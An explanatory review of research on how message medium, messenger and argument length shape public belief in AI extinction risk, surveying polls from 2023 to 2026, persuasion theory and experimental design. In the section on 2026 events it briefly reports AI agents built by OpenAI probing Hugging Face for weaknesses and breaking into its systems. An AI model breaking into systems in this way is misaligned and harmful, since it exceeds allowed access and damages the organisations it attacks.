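# How medium, messenger and argument length shape public belief about AI extinction risk

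## What would it mean for a message to change belief about AI extinction?

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. People who take the risk seriously expect AI systems to become so capable that nobody can reliably correct or stop them. They think such systems could then destroy humanity, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Many surveys ask about a broader outcome that also includes humans surviving but permanently losing control of their future. Critics call all of this speculative. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) recounts their argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and suits the technology companies.

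The claim got its best-known public wording on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks from AI, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion.

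The 2023 statement contains no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can still sign it, because even a 2% chance of everyone dying is serious. So agreement with the statement, which pollsters have often used as a question, is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers to both questions from the same audience at a Harvard book talk. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed with the statement, while 57% put the risk of extinction at 40% or higher. At least a third of these respondents therefore agreed that the risk should be a global priority but thought extinction would probably not happen.

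### Belief, concern and action

Belief, in what follows, means how likely a person thinks an outcome is. Even that narrow notion depends on the question. Kestin and Soares set no date, counted "permanent and severe disempowerment" along with extinction, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various outcomes were within the next ten years. A person could answer 60% to one and 3% to the other without contradiction. (The choice of answer boxes also shifts the numbers people give.)

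Concern is how worried a person is, and salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems that person thinks about. Policy support is what they want governments to do, and action is what they do themselves, such as signing a petition, donating, voting or writing to a legislator. People are often high on one of these measures and low on another. A nurse might put the chance of AI extinction this century at 30% if asked, but rarely think about it because she is busy with her rent and her ward's staffing. She doesn't worry about it, because she sees nothing she could do. She would tell a pollster that she favours strict regulation, but she has never signed anything. Her brother might put the chance at 1%, find that intolerable, and spend his weekends campaigning. A message could raise the nurse's estimate to 40% without changing anything else, or get her to a town meeting without changing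 her estimate.

Researchers have had problems when they measured these outcomes together. In the first of their three studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They suspected that the answers mixed how probable an outcome seemed with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in later studies. When asked separately, American respondents rated existential dangers as less likely than immediate harms such as misinformation, but expected both to have about the same impact if they occurred. Hoes and Gilardi also distinguished supporting a petition from signing one.

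People's confidence in their estimates can also change without any change in the estimates themselves. Kestin and Soares asked people how sure they were, and average confidence rose over the evening from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. A probability question alone would miss the change in someone who arrives at a talk with an estimate of 50% and leaves with the same estimate but more confidence in it.

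### Medium, messenger and length

The political scientist Harold Lasswell asked in 1948, "Who says what in what channel to whom with what effect?" (quoted in Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999). Researchers at Yale built a long programme of persuasion research on that question, and it is still a good way to sort the variables. The "who" is the messenger, the person or institution that the audience sees as making the claim. The channel is the medium, which can be text, video, live talk or conversation. One can add length to these. Short-form content runs up to about three minutes, and long-form content is anything longer, up to a whole book.

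Real campaigns vary length, medium, messenger and audience all at once. Suppose people who read a book about AI extinction end up more worried than people who watch a one-minute clip on the same theme. The cause could be the length or the medium. It could also be the messenger, since the book may come from a named specialist with a publisher and the clip from an influencer or someone unidentifiable. Or it could be the audience, because the readers chose to buy the book and spend a week of evenings on it, while the viewers came across the clip while scrolling. The Harvard event has the same problem. The audience heard a talk of about 13 minutes by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then about 35 minutes of moderated conversation with counterarguments, then questions from the floor. Nobody can say which part was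 responsible for any change in the audience's beliefs, or whether another speaker would have been as persuasive.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that changing one described attribute can change what people assume about the others. If researchers tell half of a sample that a passage comes from a book and the other half that it comes from a social media post, the book group may also picture an older, better-qualified author. The experiment then measures the combined effect of the medium and the imagined messenger.

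### Weighing arguments and following cues

The elaboration likelihood model is the most widely used explanation of why the messenger or the length might matter when the argument is the same. The social psychologists Petty and Cacioppo set it out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They wanted to explain why nearly every variable, including the use of an expert source, seemed to increase persuasion in some studies, have no effect in others and reduce it in the rest.

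Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue. They argue that people want to hold correct views but cannot scrutinise everything. How much people scrutinise a message depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them or whether they enjoy thinking hard, and on their ability, such as whether they know enough or have the television on. When both are high, people take the "central route": they test the arguments against what they already know, and the quality of the arguments determines whether they are persuaded. When either is low, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a multiple-choice exam, in which a student who has studied works through each question, while one who hasn't relies on the belief that "a" is seldom the right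 answer.

These routes are the ends of a continuum, and prior opinions can bias even careful thought. But when a change of mind comes mostly from weighing arguments, Petty and Cacioppo predict that it will last longer, resist counterargument better and guide behaviour more. That prediction is the main theoretical reason to expect a book to have effects that a clip cannot.

In the classic test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recorded report that called for a compulsory final exam before graduation. Some students believed the change might come the next year, and others that it was ten years off. Some heard eight strong arguments with statistics, and others heard eight weak ones that relied on anecdote and opinion. Some thought the report came from a commission chaired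 by a Princeton professor, and others thought it came from a high-school class. The same man read every version, and all were equally long. The scores below are attitudes towards the exam in standardised units. A group of 18 students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
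| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to who had made them, while those who would have left by then responded to the source. Each experimental group was small, and only the top two differed reliably from the group that heard no message.

The model doesn't clearly predict how people will respond to messages about AI extinction. Few things are more personally relevant than one's own death, but people may treat a danger that feels decades away as they treated the exam ten years away, in which case credentials would count for more than reasoning. The effect of length is also unclear. Petty and colleagues noted that people in an earlier experiment, which compared two arguments with six, might have sided with the longer list without thinking about the arguments. A 300-page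 book can likewise persuade someone who has only seen how long it is.

The model's effects look real but smaller than the early studies suggested. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a related finding, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then ran an improved version of the test at nine sites with 1,219 people and found the effect, though it was much smaller than first reported.

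A deeper objection is that following an expert need not be a shortcut at all. On a Bayesian view, a warning is evidence, and its weight depends on how much likelier the messenger is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't:

p(danger | warning) = p(danger) × p(warning | danger) ÷ p(warning)

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger of AI extinction is real. She believes a certain scientist would sound the alarm with probability 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't, so hearing the scientist's alarm should raise her estimate to 25%. If she believes a certain executive would sound the alarm with probability 60% either way, because alarm is good publicity, hearing it from the executive should leave her estimate at 10%. It is reasonable for her to respond differently depending on who is speaking.

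Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, compared the two models in a study with 260 participants. Argument quality and source reliability both mattered, whether or not the person receiving the advice was attentive. Reliability mattered more, with a gap of 44 percentage points between reliable and unreliable sources, compared with 13 between strong and weak arguments. I would not reject the Elaboration Likelihood Model on the basis of this result.

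 The participants judged how a fictional shopper would respond to advice, and the experimenters varied the shopper's attentiveness, never the participants' own.

Evidence from American politics also suggests that people add cues and arguments together. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues (2023)* covered 24 policy issues and 48 messages, and paired arguments with contrary signals from Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The arguments were just as persuasive despite those signals. Rand, one of the researchers, wrote in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. It is also unclear whether Petty and Cacioppo's model applies to beliefs about extinction risk. They built it to explain attitudes, which they define as general evaluations of people, objects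 and issues, whereas a probability of extinction is an estimate of fact.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

The simplest way to study a message is to ask people what they think, show them the message, and ask again. This is a pre-post study, and according to *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter on evaluating interventions, it "almost always gives a misleadingly rosy impression" of what an intervention achieved. Answers can change between the two surveys for reasons unrelated to the message. News breaks, the first survey sets people thinking, and those who gave unusually high or low answers tend to drift back towards the average. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, another textbook chapter, reports that depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before anyone had treated them.

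To tell whether a message changed people's beliefs, researchers can compare those who saw it with a group that went through everything except the message. In a randomized experiment, people are assigned to groups by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck and by what the researchers showed them. Hoes and Gilardi ran such an experiment with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about existential danger, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of one newspaper so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

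An example with invented numbers shows what the comparison group contributes. Researchers ask 2,000 people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century, and the average answer is 20%. They randomly assign half the people to watch a talk about AI extinction risk and the other half to watch a talk about gardening. That week, a serious AI accident is widely reported in the news. When the researchers ask again seven days later, the average is 28% in the group that saw the AI talk and 25% in the group that saw the gardening talk.

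(28 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points

In a pre-post study, all eight points would have looked like the effect of the talk, even though five of them came from the accident, asking the question again and whatever else happened that week.

Asking people what they believe before they see a message does no harm as long as the study has a comparison group. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* (2021) that asking beforehand makes estimates of the message's effect more precise without biasing them.

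Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. Their audience's average estimate rose by about six points, and outside news is an unlikely explanation because the event took only about an hour. A demand effect is more likely, in which people change their answers because they guess what the researcher or speaker wants to hear. The audience had just heard a man argue that AI could kill everyone, and then answered his own survey about whether they agreed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces it but doesn't remove it.

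Online experiments seem much less exposed to demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, reran five published designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers had no consistent effect. They point out that demand effects in laboratory work come mainly from subtle cues in face-to-face contact, which an online questionnaire lacks. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), also concludes that good design normally solves the problem.

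Most experiments measure belief within minutes of the message, so they don't show whether the change lasts. Persistence is the share of the original effect that remains at a later date, and measuring it requires the comparison group, just as measuring the original effect did. Suppose the researchers in the invented example return after a month and find averages of 26% in the talk group and 25% in the gardening group. The effect of the talk has fallen from three points to one, a persistence of one third. Without the gardening group, they would have seen a rise of eight points shrink to six and reported a persistence of three quarters.

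## What do people believe about AI extinction risk, and how has that changed?

Polls show what people believe before anyone tries to persuade them, but not whether a message changes minds. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the magazine *The Argument* from about three months earlier, in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Opinion almost certainly did not change that much in three months. Quinnipiac asked about concern over a possible threat, while *The Argument* asked how likely extinction was.

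Most of the earlier figures come from YouGov and Rethink Priorities. YouGov, which polls members of an online panel, began asking Americans about AI and the end of the human race in April 2023. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, ran its first survey on the subject the same month. It later measured agreement with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and published a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. News organisations began asking about the risk later. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News survey from October 2025, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed a few days after Politico's poll.

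The table shortens the questions but keeps what they asked about.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 US adults | How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years, and within 50? | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
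| June 2023 | Rethink Priorities, US adults | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| July–August 2024 | Rethink Priorities, 1,452 British adults | Which three things are most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years? (no list) | 9% named AI |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News, 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
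| May–June 2026 | *The Argument*, 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | CBS News, Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most did |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

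### How the question moves the answer

Politico's 63% combines the 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably call it moderate, so the 63% includes an unknown number of people who think AI probably won't destroy humanity.

When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100, the median answer was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could truthfully cite the median as evidence of widespread alarm, and a sceptic could cite the most common answer as evidence that people dismiss the idea.

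People's answers also depend on the time frame they are asked about. Rethink Priorities asked the same people about the next 10 years and the next 50, and the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9% to 22%. A YouGov poll earlier that month set no deadline, and 44% of respondents called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Part of the gap between 22% and 44% probably comes from the missing deadline, since some people may have had a very distant future in mind, and part from the polls' different answer options.

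The 44% figure for AI is easier to judge alongside people's answers to the same question about other dangers. In a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy per cent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really expect aliens to wipe out humanity. Many people seem to say "somewhat likely" when they mean that they can't rule something out, and some of the 44% must have meant this about AI.

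The Yahoo News survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 53% of respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central reported that 61% of the same sample also thought AI likely to keep improving and "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63 and 61 add up to 124, at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI system could escape human control without being cleverer than people. Still, it would be a mistake to treat each of these percentages as a considered forecast.

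Naming a specific cause can also raise concern. In YouGov's second poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race before the poll mentioned any cause. Later in the questionnaire, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. That is illogical, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war has reason to fear extinction. YouGov attributed the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than the general outcome it belongs to. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and about a month later 45% were concerned that AI would. This may be the same effect, but it is much weaker evidence than the nuclear comparison because a four-point gap could be chance.

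People's stated concern about AI extinction does not seem to depend on a frightening lead-in. Critics of YouGov's first poll pointed out that the extinction question came straight after one that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov moved the question with the quotation later, asked first about human extinction in general, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Concern was 46% in both polls. It is less clear what people mean by "concerned". Rethink Priorities noted that they might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

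Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. In April 2023, 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm from AI, including job losses, so daily worry about extinction alone was presumably even rarer.

Figures are also low when surveys ask people which dangers are most likely to cause extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause from a list, and 4% chose AI while 42% chose nuclear war. Other surveys have used open questions that don't mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction this century, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Rethink Priorities put a similar question to Britons in 2024.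 Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%. AI came up in 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

YouGov had earlier asked Britons to pick up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI. They seem to have picked about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the open-ended survey wrote down three, so one would have expected AI's share to be lower with the list. Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations. People may not think of AI extinction until someone brings it up, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out to avoid looking silly.

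An earlier survey bears on the second explanation. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to guess what percentage of Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they held that view themselves. People who hide an embarrassing opinion may still reveal it when asked what others think, so the gap might mean that a few people were keeping quiet. It might also mean that people overestimate how alarmed others are.

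If AI extinction mostly doesn't come to mind, low salience is as much a problem for campaigners as disbelief. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reported that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, which leaves roughly 2% who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. Most of the 6% therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably cared about AI for other reasons.

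Concern about extinction extends to people who are familiar with AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age could explain part of this gap if younger people use AI more, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. But *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) found the opposite age pattern for danger in general. Older Americans agreed more than younger ones with statements about AI's risks, including one that it "poses significant danger". Younger people may therefore be more receptive to messages about extinction, and older people to messages about danger in general.

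### Why people disagreed with the 2023 statement

In an earlier survey, 26% of respondents disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rethink Priorities then put the statement to a new sample, of whom 31.2% disagreed, asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and sorted the objections by theme. The percentages that follow are shares of those who disagreed, and one person could raise several objections.

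The most common objection, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many respondents objected to the statement's own comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. This objection was more common among younger dissenters (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). Someone can think other problems matter more and still think that AI might kill everyone, or support laws to prevent that. Rethink Priorities suggested that comparisons with other grave threats might put some people off, but its data couldn't show whether they had.

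Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction. That is about 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of 31.2%), although others may have thought the same and written something else. Some of the people who gave this answer saw other dangers in AI, such as governments using it against their own citizens.

AI was not a threat yet, according to 21.6% of respondents. One couldn't get Apple's Siri to take down text messages reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people concluded from AI's current limitations that we needn't worry about it now. That conclusion requires further assumptions, for instance that AI won't improve quickly or that there will be time to react once it does, but few respondents stated any.

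The remaining objections were rarer. Some 8.8% thought people would always control AI because they program it or could switch it off. The same share pointed to AI's benefits. Another 5% thought AI incapable of serious harm, usually because it lacks consciousness or emotions, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

News about AI can prove some of these objections wrong, such as the claims that AI is too feeble or that it only does what its programmers tell it. Such news would not sway someone who thinks climate change is more urgent. The figures are from 2023, when people could still cite Siri's dictation as evidence of what AI could do. By 2026, an objector would have had to explain away AI agents that broke into another company's systems.

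### What has changed since 2023

Because wording matters so much, only a question that pollsters have repeated word for word can show a trend. In April 2023, 48% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm. In September 2026, 34% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said more harm. Differences in how pollsters ask the question can produce a gap that large even between polls taken three months apart. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", offered fewer answer options than Rethink Priorities, and found that just 9% expected more good and 41% expected more harm.

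YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is the longest-running survey question on extinction. It appears in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and in a MarketingProfs report on a late 2024 survey. The most recent results for the whole public are in YouGov (2026).

| Date of survey | US sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | YouGov: 46% |
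| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | YouGov: 43% |
| 2024 | Americans | YouGov: 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | MarketingProfs: 36% |
| March 2025 | Americans | YouGov: 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | YouGov: 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | YouGov: 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose again, and in the spring of 2026 it was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, and the margin on the difference between two such polls is about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²). The nine-point rise from the late-2024 low is therefore too large to be sampling error, while the six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only slightly larger than the margin. The two points gained after that could easily be chance.

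The totals hide a change among those who were not concerned. Between November 2023 and the spring of 2026, those "not at all" concerned fell from 23% to 16%, while those who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%, a larger increase than the rise in concern. This matters to anyone who hopes to persuade the public, because people who are unsure are probably easier to reach than people who have rejected the idea.

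Americans became more worried about AI in general even as fewer of them were concerned that it would end the human race. Jamie E and Moss compared answers to Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry in April and June 2023, in mid-2024, and in early 2025, when they surveyed about 5,600 adults. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% to 56%. A randomly chosen person from the last survey would be more worried than one from the first about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Nearly all of the rise in worry came before mid-2024.

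News coverage may be one reason. YouGov first asked its question in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. Extinction may have been unusually prominent in the news that month and later been replaced by more ordinary harms, but the polls can't confirm this.

Views of AI's broader effects also grew more negative before the events of summer 2026. YouGov found that the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% the following spring. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reported that in June 2026, 71% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI.

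### The events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Express Tribune reported that the agents had probed the platform for weaknesses two months earlier. According to SmarterArticles, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned on 8 September, and within days a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Politico's pollster was interviewing people by 13 September. CBS News published its poll on 18 September, and Quinnipiac published its own on 30 September.

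The break-in and the warnings may have produced September's high numbers, but the polls can't establish this because none of the three has an earlier result for the same question about survival or extinction. The timing fits, and Jamie E and Moss wrote in 2025 that they would expect a major AI-related event to affect how much people worry. Politico's 63% is ten points above the Yahoo News figure from October 2025, but Yahoo News counted people who thought destruction at least somewhat likely, while Politico counted people who saw at least a moderate risk. The different answer options could explain the entire gap.

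Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI would do more harm or good in daily life. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good, which the pollster called "little changed" from 30 March. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good, so on this measure opinion soured before the break-in and then held steady. Belief in extinction may still have risen over those months without affecting these answers, because a warning that AI may kill everyone within a decade gives people little reason to change their view of its everyday uses.

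YouGov's question on the end of the human race would be a better guide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September, reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed. But a comparison with 2023 reflects everything that happened over three years, including the fall and recovery described above. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the week of the insider warnings.

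Even if a poll repeated its question exactly, the cause of a change in the answers would be uncertain. Suppose YouGov had found 55% concerned in late September, ten points more than in the spring. The rise could have come from the break-in, the warnings, or the public calls to slow AI development by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, which The Express Tribune mentions alongside Politico's results. Concern had also been climbing since late 2024, so some of the rise might have happened without any of these events. Because all Americans lived through the same summer, there is no comparison group that missed the news.

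Publication dates can mislead as well. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, presented Pew's results on 18 August, weeks after the break-in. But Pew did the interviews on 22–28 June, before the break-in happened, so a reader who went by the article's date would mistake the results for evidence of how the public reacted to it.

Pollsters also choose when to ask. Three of the polls in the first table appeared within about two weeks of one another in September 2026, during heavy news coverage of the subject, and YouGov's first poll followed the open letter of 2023. If pollsters ask about extinction mostly around the time of alarming news, published figures will tend to reflect the public at its most anxious, and there will be few figures from quieter months to compare them with. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled Americans again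 in early autumn, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% held that view. The question was about the pace of development, so the result can't show whether September's concern about extinction lasted.

A survey already under way when news of the September resignation broke would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before the resignation with people who answered the day after, using the same questions and recruitment method. A slow trend would hardly affect a comparison over two days. Researchers would still need to check that similar people responded on both days, since those already anxious about AI might be quicker to open a survey about it once it was in the headlines.

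## Do short arguments for AI extinction risk change minds?

In several experiments, researchers have tested short messages about AI as a threat to humanity, such as a few headlines, a paragraph or a one-page article. Readers usually become slightly more alarmed, but in the smaller studies this change is hard to distinguish from the effect of careless or inconsistent answers.

### Headlines about catastrophe

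Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest of these tests, in three studies between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, all through the website Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Nobody could take part twice. In every study, one group read the five headlines about catastrophe, each with a short lead text.

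Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. Researchers usually count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With 69 tests, three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard to account for the number of tests. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with reading nothing. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

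| Study | What people rated | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
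| 3 | AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a short message about AI catastrophe has any effect. Two separate samples, recruited four months apart, moved by almost the same amount. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale and the other three not moving.

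The third row shows a weaker result. The rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with about 6% for the rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale, and the ten-point result is not statistically significant after the adjustment. People may choose less consistently among ten options than among five, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The true effect may also be closer to 3% than to 6%.

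All three rows come from the question that mixed probability with severity. The headlines could convince a reader that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet the reader might still think one very unlikely. So the experiment is good evidence that headlines make AI seem more dangerous, but weaker evidence that they raise estimates of the chance of extinction.

### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test what they call the distraction hypothesis, which is the critics' complaint about distraction. If the critics are right, people who have just read about catastrophe should rate problems such as bias and misinformation as less serious than people who have read nothing do.

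Catastrophe headlines mostly didn't reduce readers' concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm in the table are positive, including the only clearly significant one, from the first study. Perhaps frightening news about AI makes it seem more powerful, and so more capable of ordinary harm too. The one negative estimate is from the second study, where readers of the catastrophe headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. That result narrowly missed significance, but the third study used the same question with a larger sample and found a slight rise, so the earlier drop was probably chance.

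In the third study, even people who had read only about catastrophe rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

That wording is suitably careful, because the critics' complaint is only partly about what readers think. Front-page space and legislative hearings are limited. If extinction fills them, biased hiring software gets less coverage and less scrutiny, even if readers remain just as worried about it. An experiment that shows people five headlines can't detect this crowding out, but it does count against the simpler claim that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI and that extinction uses it up.

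### One argument at a time

Headlines can report that experts are worried or that a danger exists, but they leave little room for reasons. In September 2024, Katja Grace published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It reports how people responded when they read arguments for AI risk. Grace and her colleague Nathan Young had written up ten such arguments and were curious whether the ones they thought weak would also leave the public unmoved.

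AI Impacts ran four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. It found the participants through Positly, a recruitment website, and required only that they be in America. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

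In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% (about 100 people) raised their estimate and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average estimate began at 24%, with a median of 11%, and the real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap of at least 25 people between the two groups would still occur about 7% of the time. The arguments probably had some effect, but chance could explain the whole result.

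The way people entered their answers greatly affected how often those answers changed. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions. Grace thought this was because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place if you have forgotten the number. Much of the movement in that group may therefore not reflect people changing their minds.

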